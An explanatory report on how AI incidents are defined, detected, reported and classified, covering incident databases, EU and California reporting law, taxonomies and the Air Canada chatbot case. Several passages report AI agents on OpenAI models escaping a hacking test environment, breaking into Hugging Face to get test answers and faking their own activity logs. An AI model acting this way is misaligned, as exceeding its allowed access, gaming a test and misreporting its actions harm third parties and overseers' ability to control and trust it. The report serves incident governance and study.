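# How failures of deployed AI systems are identified, classified and analysed

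## What an AI incident is and who reviews it

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events that outside researchers and volunteers maintain, gives three examples on its *About* page: a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm sets off a "flash crash" in which billions of dollars change hands, and a facial recognition system causes the arrest of an innocent person. An incident review is the organised inquiry that follows, in which reviewers try to establish what happened, why, and what should change.

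Airlines, hospitals and computer security teams have held reviews like this for decades, but people who review AI systems are still settling the basics, including which events count as incidents. The definition matters because it determines which events a company has to report and which ones a database editor writes up, and people can learn little from events that left no record.

### Hazard, failure, near miss and harm

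Suppose a warehouse robot arm has a camera system that should stop it whenever a person comes within reach. The system is bad at detecting people in dim light, and one corner of the warehouse is dim. This is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, even before anything has happened. One evening a worker walks into the corner and the arm keeps moving. This is a failure, because the system does not do what it should. A colleague cuts the power in time, so this is also a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A month later the same failure happens with nobody near the switch, and the arm breaks a worker's wrist, which is a harm.

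Events do not always involve all four. A chatbot can fail without causing harm if it gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on. Harm can also occur when software works as its makers intended, such as when a swindler clones a voice to empty someone's bank account. A list of AI failures would therefore only partly overlap with a list of AI incidents.

This boundary is unclear in law too. The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "incident or malfunctioning" without defining either word. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance defines a malfunction as a system's failure to perform as intended or to match the performance its provider documented. It defines an incident more loosely, as an unplanned deviation in performance, particularly one with actual or potential bad consequences. The guidance also advises against drawing a strict line between the two.

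### Four definitions

The AI Incident Database has the most inclusive definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system had an important part in the chain of events. The system need not be the only cause, and nobody need have broken the law. The database's editors apply a but-for test, leaving out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The definition includes the word "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether every claim is true.

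In the guide, an event is a "near harm" if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system broke the chain. If a colleague cuts the robot's power, the event is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because the safeguard is built into the system. Dangers that have not yet produced any event belong to a separate class, "issues". The AI Incident Database gives the example of altered street signs that can fool a vision system, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

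The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human, labour or intellectual property rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is a hazard. This category includes near misses, although separating the two was useful in the warehouse example. The paper classes more severe events as serious incidents, such as a death, or as disasters, which disrupt a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

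The other two definitions come from laws, and they decide who has to file a report. Neither law defines "incident" in general, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to any of these outcomes:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
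- a breach of the duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlike the other clauses, the rights clause has no threshold of seriousness in the Act's wording. According to the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), the reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring. Article 55 covers reporting by providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

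California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower again. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
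- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control. Only the clause on deception covers events in which nobody has yet been harmed. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition.

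### Three test cases

Three cases show the differences. In the first column below, an automated car kills a pedestrian. In the second, automated cars run red lights and hit nobody. Uber's cars did this in an incident that *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites as a near harm. In the third column, a popular chatbot or translation system slightly harms each of several thousand users.

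| Definition | Pedestrian killed | Red lights run, nobody hit | Slight harm to thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: "incident" | Yes | Yes, as near harm | Yes, if it goes beyond routine inconvenience |
| OECD: "incident" | Yes, and a serious one | No, a hazard | Yes, and possibly a serious one |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Yes | No | Only through the rights clause, or if some outcome is serious |
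| California SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Only if a frontier model was out of control | No | No |

The red-light case is harder to classify than its row of answers suggests. If a safety driver had braked in time, an editor would have to decide whether the driver was part of the system. Atherton and McGregor say human operators can be part of an AI system, but they also require that whatever prevented the harm be independent of the system. An editor could defend either reading of a driver whose job is to take over. The event would go into the database if the driver counted as an outside intervention, but might stay out if the driver counted as a safeguard that worked.

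Slight, repeated harm divides the definitions more deeply. Perset and Aranda wrote "series of events" into the OECD wording so that an accumulation of small incidents could amount to a serious one. SB 53 rules this out, since its thresholds apply to a single incident. The EU's reporting duty has a side door: it also covers "widespread infringements", which are breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several member states. The database takes such harms in, but Paeth and colleagues call them perhaps the hardest incidents to analyse and compare, because the damage may not be visible in any one person's case. (Whether several thousand slight harms make one incident or several thousand is a separate problem of counting.)

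A real event has since tested the California definition. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built on two models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were taking an internal test of their hacking ability. They got out of the closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

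Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already examined SB 53 and found it unclear whether the law required a report. Nobody was hurt and the losses were small, so only the deception clause might have applied. It was uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every means available, and even harder to say that the breach demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 requires a report only after such questions have been settled, when the report is supposed to produce the information needed to settle them.

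The Office of Emergency Services replies that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A wider duty would mean more work for the companies and for the officials who read the reports. But a report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a statement of whether the model was in internal use. That small burden is a weak reason to leave out a break-in at another company. OpenAI now wants a broader law too. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company wants mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, though one industry executive he interviewed said the cost would fall hardest on smaller rivals.

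### Who reviews an incident, and with what powers

The company that built or ran the system is nearly always the first to review an incident, because it has the logs. It can question its own staff, rerun the model and ship a fix the same day. It also chooses what to publish. Its review, usually called a post-mortem, is therefore often the most detailed account available and the one with the clearest conflict of interest. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to disclose much. Arnold and Llerena also worry that a mostly voluntary system discourages disclosure, because companies that report incidents attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

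A safety regulator can compel a company to provide information, and in many industries it can also order a remedy and seek fines. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, can order a recall. A regulator's conclusions are legal ones, such as that a product has a safety defect or that a company broke a rule. Public bodies that oversee frontier AI have fewer powers. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports that developers submit, and the state can seek civil penalties for violations. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities also need investigative powers, since they often cannot know which details they want until something serious has happened.

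The best-known independent investigation board is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents and some road crashes. It can subpoena records and witnesses. It states the "probable cause" of an accident and issues recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone, order a recall or force a company to take its advice, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. These limits are deliberate, because people tend to speak more freely to an investigator who cannot punish them, and a board that writes no rules has none of its own to defend. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the choice between regulatory and non-regulatory agencies as a design question for AI. The NTSB deals with AI only when it is used in transport, so the Hugging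 Face breach was outside its remit.

Courts can compel documents and sworn testimony, award damages and order a company to change its conduct. But a court decides whether a defendant is liable on the claims before it, which is a narrower question than why a system failed, and a settlement can end the case without any finding. The Hugging Face breach is now the subject of a lawsuit. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company. He sued in November 2026, and according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), he alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, which no court has yet ruled on.

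Outside researchers cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. Most work from news stories, court filings and company statements, so their conclusions can be no more reliable than those sources. Occasionally a company gives researchers access under certain conditions. OpenAI did this after the breach with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered 18 days of activity, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity well before that, in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their account of what the agents did may be sound, but it omits OpenAI's own conduct as a condition of access, so it does not clear the company of fault.

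### The steps of a review

A full review has six steps, whoever carries it out. The robot arm can stand in for any system.

1. Detect the event. The colleague who cut the power has to tell someone, or the near miss disappears.
2. Preserve the evidence. Someone saves the camera footage and the software version before a technician resets the machine. Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards existed on paper. AI agents make this step harder: METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had faked parts of their own activity logs.
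3. Classify it. Reviewers label the event with categories from a taxonomy, a fixed set that lets them find other cases of a camera system missing people in dim light.
4. Find the causes. The poor camera system is one contributing factor. The lighting is another, and so is the decision to run the arm in that corner.
5. Remedy it. The company can retrain the camera system, light the corner or keep people out of it, and it may owe the injured worker compensation.
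6. Check the remedy. Engineers move a dummy through the corner in dim light, count how often the arm stops, and keep counting once the arm is back at work. This step is easy to forget. Even Sidhu and colleagues, who follow the process from definitions through monitoring and reporting, end their survey at analysis.

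## How failures are detected and reported

A failure of an AI system can come to light in five ways: the operator's monitoring software flags it, a user complains, a journalist writes about it, someone submits it to a public database, or a company files a report that the law requires. Many failures are reported in several of these ways. For example, a customer's complaint becomes a news story, which a volunteer then sends to a database. At each stage somebody decides whether to pass the report on, and some detail is lost.

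### Monitoring by the operator

Companies that run online services use monitors, programs that track measurements such as response times and raise an alarm when one crosses a limit. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Microsoft, a monitor that opens a high-severity ticket if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. An on-call engineer reads the ticket and either dismisses it or works on it with the team responsible.

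Companies that run language models also monitor content, and Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of this monitoring. Fast classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and suspect, screen prompts and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flag. Other programs periodically search the stored logs for failures that the live checks missed.

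Monitors detect only the kinds of failure that someone set them up to measure. Chen and colleagues measured how often monitors miss incidents, using Microsoft's database of incidents in its cloud services, through which it hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI from June 2020 to February 2024, and an equal number from other services. Engineers or customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in other services.

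Most of these were not AI incidents in the sense of events that harm someone. In a sample of severe cases, 49.8% were slow or failing services and 35.7% were failed deployments. The other 14.5% are more like the events in a public incident database. In these cases, the model ran without error but returned something bad, such as a useless answer or harmful text that a content filter should have stopped. Users often have to report these failures, because a monitor that counts errors does not detect nonsense that a server returns on time.

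Sidhu and colleagues take the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automated monitoring, but some of it may only reflect how new the services were. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. The data also come from one company and stop in early 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to how much monitors miss today, although the reason they miss bad answers remains.

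More sensitive monitors would catch more failures, but they would also raise more false alarms, which take engineers' time away from real faults. For generative AI services, 11.0% of monitor alarms were false, compared with 3.8% for other services. Reports from people were false less often, at 6.6%, but about 14% of the incidents they reported had to be reassigned to another team, compared with about 9% of those that monitors detected. This is because a monitor's ticket usually includes the name of the failing service, while a customer can only describe what appeared on the screen. Engineers also took longer to resolve the incidents that people reported. Part of that delay may come from the incidents themselves, if those that monitors miss tend to be unusual.

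### Complaints and the press

A complaint can reveal what logs don't record, such as that an answer was wrong or a decision hurt someone. Sidhu and colleagues point out that operators may have no way other than complaints to detect harms spread thinly over many people. But the person affected has to know that an AI system was involved, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications. Support staff then decide which complaints to pass on to engineers. The evidence can also be scattered across companies. If a shop's chatbot runs on one company's model and another company's servers, a complaint to the shop may never reach the people who could fix the model.

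Journalists draw on complaints, police reports, lawsuits and leaks, and choose stories for their news value. They are more likely to cover the first time a robotaxi blocks a fire engine than the fiftieth, although the fiftieth is better evidence of whether the company has fixed the problem. Their reports also omit technical detail. Paeth and colleagues have found that reports of crashes involving the same car model often contain nothing to distinguish the causes. Reporters may also combine the separate episodes of a disinformation campaign into one narrative, leaving out the specifics that a database editor needs.

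### Three public databases

The public databases of AI incidents follow a model from older industries, especially aviation. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes how two US agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, maintain databases of accidents, which cause serious damage or casualties, and of near misses and other precursors that expose a weakness. NASA's system depends on voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, whose names NASA removes before it shares anything. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, but it agrees, with some exceptions, not to use the reports against the people who sent them.

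The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme in cybersecurity was another precedent. It gives each publicly known software flaw a single identifier, so that people know they are discussing the same one. The AI databases have copied the catalogue and the identifiers, but they have no comparable supply of reports from insiders and depend mainly on information that is already public.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and a leaderboard credits the people who submit the most. A report is usually a news article, but it can also be a legal filing or a company's public statement. Human editors decide whether the event meets the database's definition of an incident and, if it does, whether the report belongs to an existing entry or needs a new one. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues counted 96 named submitters and more than 3,300 reports from about 1,200 websites. By late July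 2026 the database held 1,597 incidents. Editors can add an entry long after the event. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 entries added from February to April 2026, and some of them describe earlier events.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from the public, but it has a different test for admitting them. In the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident is a sudden disruption or crisis that has become public and has caused or could cause harm. A failure that a company kept secret would therefore not qualify, even if someone could prove it. The repository's scope is also wider, since it covers simpler forms of automation as well as AI. Each entry gathers the coverage of one case.

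The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), the system tracks incidents and hazards in mainstream news media around the world every day. It groups articles about the same event into one entry. Software can process far more articles than volunteers could, but each entry receives less human judgement. The monitor also depends more directly than the other two on what the press chooses to cover, since it can't include an event that no mainstream outlet reported.

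### The editors' hard cases

Editors first have to decide where an incident begins and ends. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm to the families could be considered over. An editor could justify creating one entry for the whole scandal or a separate entry for each family.

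A translation system with a gender bias can make the same mistake for thousands of people, and a separate entry for each would make other incidents in the database hard to find. Editors therefore classify an event as a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already on file. Disinformation campaigns are harder to divide into incidents because their content keeps changing and crosses borders. Editors gave a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, its own entry because it had enough coverage, but they recorded some broader Russian campaigns as single, continuing incidents.

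Sometimes editors can identify a harm but no specific victim. Researchers alleged that YouTube's recommendation system showed videos about election fraud disproportionately to users who already doubted the election result. The editors accepted this as an incident, although it is uncertain whether any individual viewer was worse off. Calling it an incident depends on treating political polarisation as a harm to society.

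Other facts cannot be established. The editors' but-for test requires comparing the event with one that never took place. The company's logs might help, but they may not have recorded the relevant inputs or may have been destroyed. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, and they suggest that reviewers label each claim as known or merely possible instead of waiting for certainty.

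### Linking new reports automatically

Editors of the AI Incident Database have to recognise when differing news reports describe the same incident. One of the database's oldest entries concerns a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey that punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers received treatment, and according to another, 24 went to hospital. Matching reports takes time because the database holds thousands of them, and two editors may group the same reports differently.

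Russo and colleagues built a tool that suggests matches. It works in three steps:

1. It joins the title and text of the new report, removes very common words, and converts the rest into a vector, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for every incident on file.
2. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the report's vector and each incident's vector. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and lower as they diverge.
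3. It lists the incidents from the highest score down, and an editor chooses from the top of the list.

The researchers used an October 2024 snapshot of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They trained several models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on 475 reports. The best model included the correct incident in its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the reports, or 77.2% when given only titles. BM25, a standard method that matches words rather than meanings, reached 58.4%.

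A second experiment imitated the growth of the database. The researchers put the training reports in date order and added them in five batches of 571, testing the model after each. Top-three accuracy rose from 92.1% after the first batch to 95.3% after the last, but it fell to 88.3% after the third. The researchers nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent.

The tool could save editors a lot of searching, but these high scores are for an easier task than the one editors face. It ranks existing incidents and produces a list even when the event is new, so a person still has to decide whether any of the suggestions is right. The database also averages nearly five reports per incident, so for many test reports the model had probably already trained on other articles about the same event. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried the tool in the editors' daily work, where two similar crashes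 with little technical detail would be a harder test than the bear repellent.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to tell investors about important events. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined whether these companies' filings disclose AI incidents. They took the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database that were dated from 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed US companies that had developed or used the system or had some other connection to the event. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident and graded the most specific disclosure they found.

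| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often loose, matching both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have cost them money or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company whose pricing software had led it to overpay for houses, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary. Severity seemed to matter less. Only two of the 42 incidents that the researchers rated severe appeared in any specific form, although seven disclosures in total are too few to rule out a link between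 severity and disclosure.

To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents they had graded as undisclosed, and found nothing they had missed. The result also held when they extended the period to two years. The result depends heavily on a few companies, since Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of the incidents. When they left out the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining incidents were still undisclosed.

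The finding is not evidence that companies broke the law. Securities law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company the size of Alphabet can be involved in dozens of incidents without any visible effect on its accounts. The study shows that investors cannot rely on filings to learn about incidents the press has covered. Because it began with public events, it cannot show how many failures companies know about that never reached the press.

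Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the US securities regulator define "material AI incidents", such as systematic model failures and major outages, along the lines of its 2023 rule on cyberattacks. Companies would then probably report more large failures in their filings. However, they would still only have to report failures that are important to investors, which may exclude a wrongful arrest that matters enormously to the person arrested but barely affects the share price.

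### Reporting duties in law

Some sectors already have compulsory reporting. Makers of automated vehicles, for example, must report crashes to the US road safety regulator. General AI laws with reporting duties are newer. The main ones are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and only some of their duties have practical effect as of December 2026.

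| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority where the incident occurred, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies on paper, but the high-risk rules do not start until December 2027 |
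| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The state, with oversight by an office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

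Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system. The table gives the latest permissible reporting times, counted from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the organisation using the system, called the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. To meet the deadline, a provider can submit an incomplete report and finish it later. The provider must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Once informed, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

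Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the rules on high-risk AI. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted an amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, that kept that date for Article 73 but postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk and what their providers must do. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers probably don't have to report on high-risk systems until the rules that define them apply, so Article 73 is likely to produce few reports until the end of 2027.

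The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) noted in July that the European Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 and that several member states had not yet appointed authorities. The Omnibus also redirects some reports to the AI Office, which passes the information on to the national authority. This will apply in most cases where the same company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

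California's reporting duty is already in force, but few events meet its definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services must also provide a channel for the public to report incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, so outside researchers will learn less from the reports than officials do. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but sets a much shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred.

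Under all of these laws, the company first decides whether its system probably caused the harm and whether the harm was serious enough to report. If the company doesn't file a report, the authority may have no reason to ask for one.

### Near misses

Few near misses are reported through the routes described so far. There is no injured person to complain and usually no story for a journalist, so near misses seldom appear in the public databases. Article 73 does not require them to be reported, and only the deception clause of SB 53 covers events that have done no harm. Often only the operator's staff know that a near miss happened.

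A near miss can have the same causes as a disaster, so engineers can use it to find those causes before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect near misses as part of their detection systems, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early among the aims of Article 73, but a reporting duty that begins once someone has died or suffered serious harm starts late for that purpose.

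The usual objection to a duty to report near misses is that it would overwhelm both companies and authorities. If only one in a hundred of the generative AI incidents in the Microsoft data had counted as a near miss, a single company would have sent in more than a thousand reports in under four years. The content filters of a popular chatbot could generate far more, and officials might miss the important ones. A broad duty could also encourage companies to monitor less, since they cannot report what they have not noticed.

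A duty to report near misses would be unworkable if the definition included every harmful prompt that a filter blocks. A law could exclude most events in which a built-in safeguard worked, as the AI Incident Database does.

Aviation also offers only limited support for a broad reporting duty, because NASA's collection of near misses is voluntary. US aircraft operators must immediately report a short list of serious events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. A similar list for AI might include an agent that escapes its test environment or a safety filter that stops working across a whole service. Such events should be rare and fairly easy to recognise, and engineers would have to investigate them anyway, so the objection about burden has little force against a duty this narrow.

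Everything else could be reported voluntarily. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has called for a national database where US companies could report incidents and emerging threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Companies that report near misses would probably need protections like those pilots have, since a company has little reason to tell an agency about an embarrassing event if the agency might fine it.

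## How incidents are classified

A reviewer, called a coder or annotator, classifies an incident by filling in the fields of a taxonomy. Most fields have a fixed list of answers.

Most taxonomies classify incidents either by the harm that resulted or by why the failure occurred. For the warehouse robot arm, the harm is a broken wrist, and part of the cause is a camera system that misses people in dim light. A regulator setting priorities would group the incident with other injuries, while an engineer would group it with other vision failures, including those that hurt nobody.

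Outsiders can usually identify the harm from an AI incident more easily than its cause. Injuries and financial losses tend to appear in news reports and court files, but Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact causes.

### The CSET harm framework

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developed its framework while annotating about 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements before they call something an AI harm:

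1. a victim, which may be a person, a group, a company, a place or a thing
2. harm, whether actual or potential
3. a direct link between that harm and what the system did
4. a system that counts as AI

CSET calls harm that definitely occurred an "event". It calls harm that reasonably could have occurred, or still could, an "issue". Issues include near misses but also less immediate dangers. If a self-driving car runs a red light at an empty crossing, for example, that is an issue but not a near miss.

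The framework then separates tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which generally cannot be observed directly. In CSET's version for the AI Incident Database, the tangible categories are physical injury (even scraped skin), financial loss and physical damage. The intangible categories are harmful content such as misinformation, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Tangible harm requires a victim who could in principle be identified, while for intangible harm it is enough to describe the group affected, such as people whose photographs a company used to train an image generator.

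The third and fourth elements exclude some events that look like AI incidents. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall, but staff had failed to set its brakes after a maintenance check, so the harm was not linked to the AI. A formula for estimating kidney function included a multiplier for race that understated the risk to Black patients, probably affecting the care of tens of thousands of people. CSET does not count the formula's effects as AI harm because its definition of AI excludes rule-based and purely statistical methods.

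Annotators also record the sector, the developer and deployer, the number of people hurt, the basis of any discrimination and the system's level of autonomy. Autonomy has three levels: the system acts with nobody watching, it acts while a person watches and can override it, or it makes suggestions that a person can follow or ignore. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classify each incident independently before peer review.

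Annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and so failed to show the match. Some people would call this an inconvenience, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

### Goals, Methods and Failures

Pittaras and McGregor designed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) to record causes. Coders describe the system's goal, its technology and the technical failure that contributed to the incident. They enter each of these as "known" or "potential", which makes six label fields. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "known" means the label almost certainly applies and "potential" means it probably does. Coders can attach the passage that supports a label and explain their reasoning in a comment.

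For the robot arm, "visual object detection" would be a known technology, since the camera has to detect people. "Limited dataset" would be only a potential failure unless the company revealed how few dim images it had used in training. The "known" and "potential" labels let an expert record an educated guess without presenting it as a finding. A researcher who later adds the two categories together loses that distinction.

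Turri and Dzombak (2022) argue in *Why We Need to Know More* that incident databases record too few of the observable details that experts could use to infer causes. They recommend recording a system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, and changes such as retraining. Companies hold most of that information, so improving the incident report form would not by itself make it available.

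### The MIT causal and domain taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a collection of AI risks that researchers extracted from published sources. It has two taxonomies, both of which the AI Incident Database now applies to incidents. The causal taxonomy has three fields, set out on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page:

- Entity: AI, human or other
- Intent: intentional, unintentional or other
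- Timing: before deployment, after deployment or other

The domain taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 23 subdomains (24 in newer versions), such as "false or misleading information" (3.1) and "lack of capability or robustness" (7.3).

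The domain taxonomy is only roughly a scheme for recording harm, though Sidhu and colleagues class it as one, along with CSET's. It includes "malicious actors", which describes a source of harm, and "lack of capability", which is a kind of failure. It also has no category for death, injury or financial loss. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) filled that gap with a severity scale based on CSET's harm categories. Some subdomains, such as competition between AI developers, describe long-term risks that will rarely appear as a single incident.

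### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD's scheme is a reporting form that covers both harm and cause. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts from 88 criteria drawn from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its incident monitor, its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. It keeps the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four sources and adds 19 that cover important gaps. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory.

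| Dimension | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system is related to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; organisations that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; link to unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | None | Affected stakeholders; effects on human rights; associated AI principles |
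| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | None | Task; maximum level of autonomy |
| Other | None | Actions taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |

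Submitters can describe how the system relates to the incident by choosing one or more of six answers: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. They can also write their own.

This choice of mandatory fields is a little odd. Submitters must state how the system contributed to the incident, which can take investigators months to establish, but they can omit the date and the system's name, which an editor would need to tell whether two reports describe the same event. A short mandatory list makes sense because anyone can submit a report, but most people would find the date easier to supply than the cause.

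### One case in four schemes

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after booking. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* quotes the answer, which gave him 90 days from the date of the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the opposite rule, but Moffatt did not open it. Air Canada's staff later told him the airline did not allow retroactive applications.

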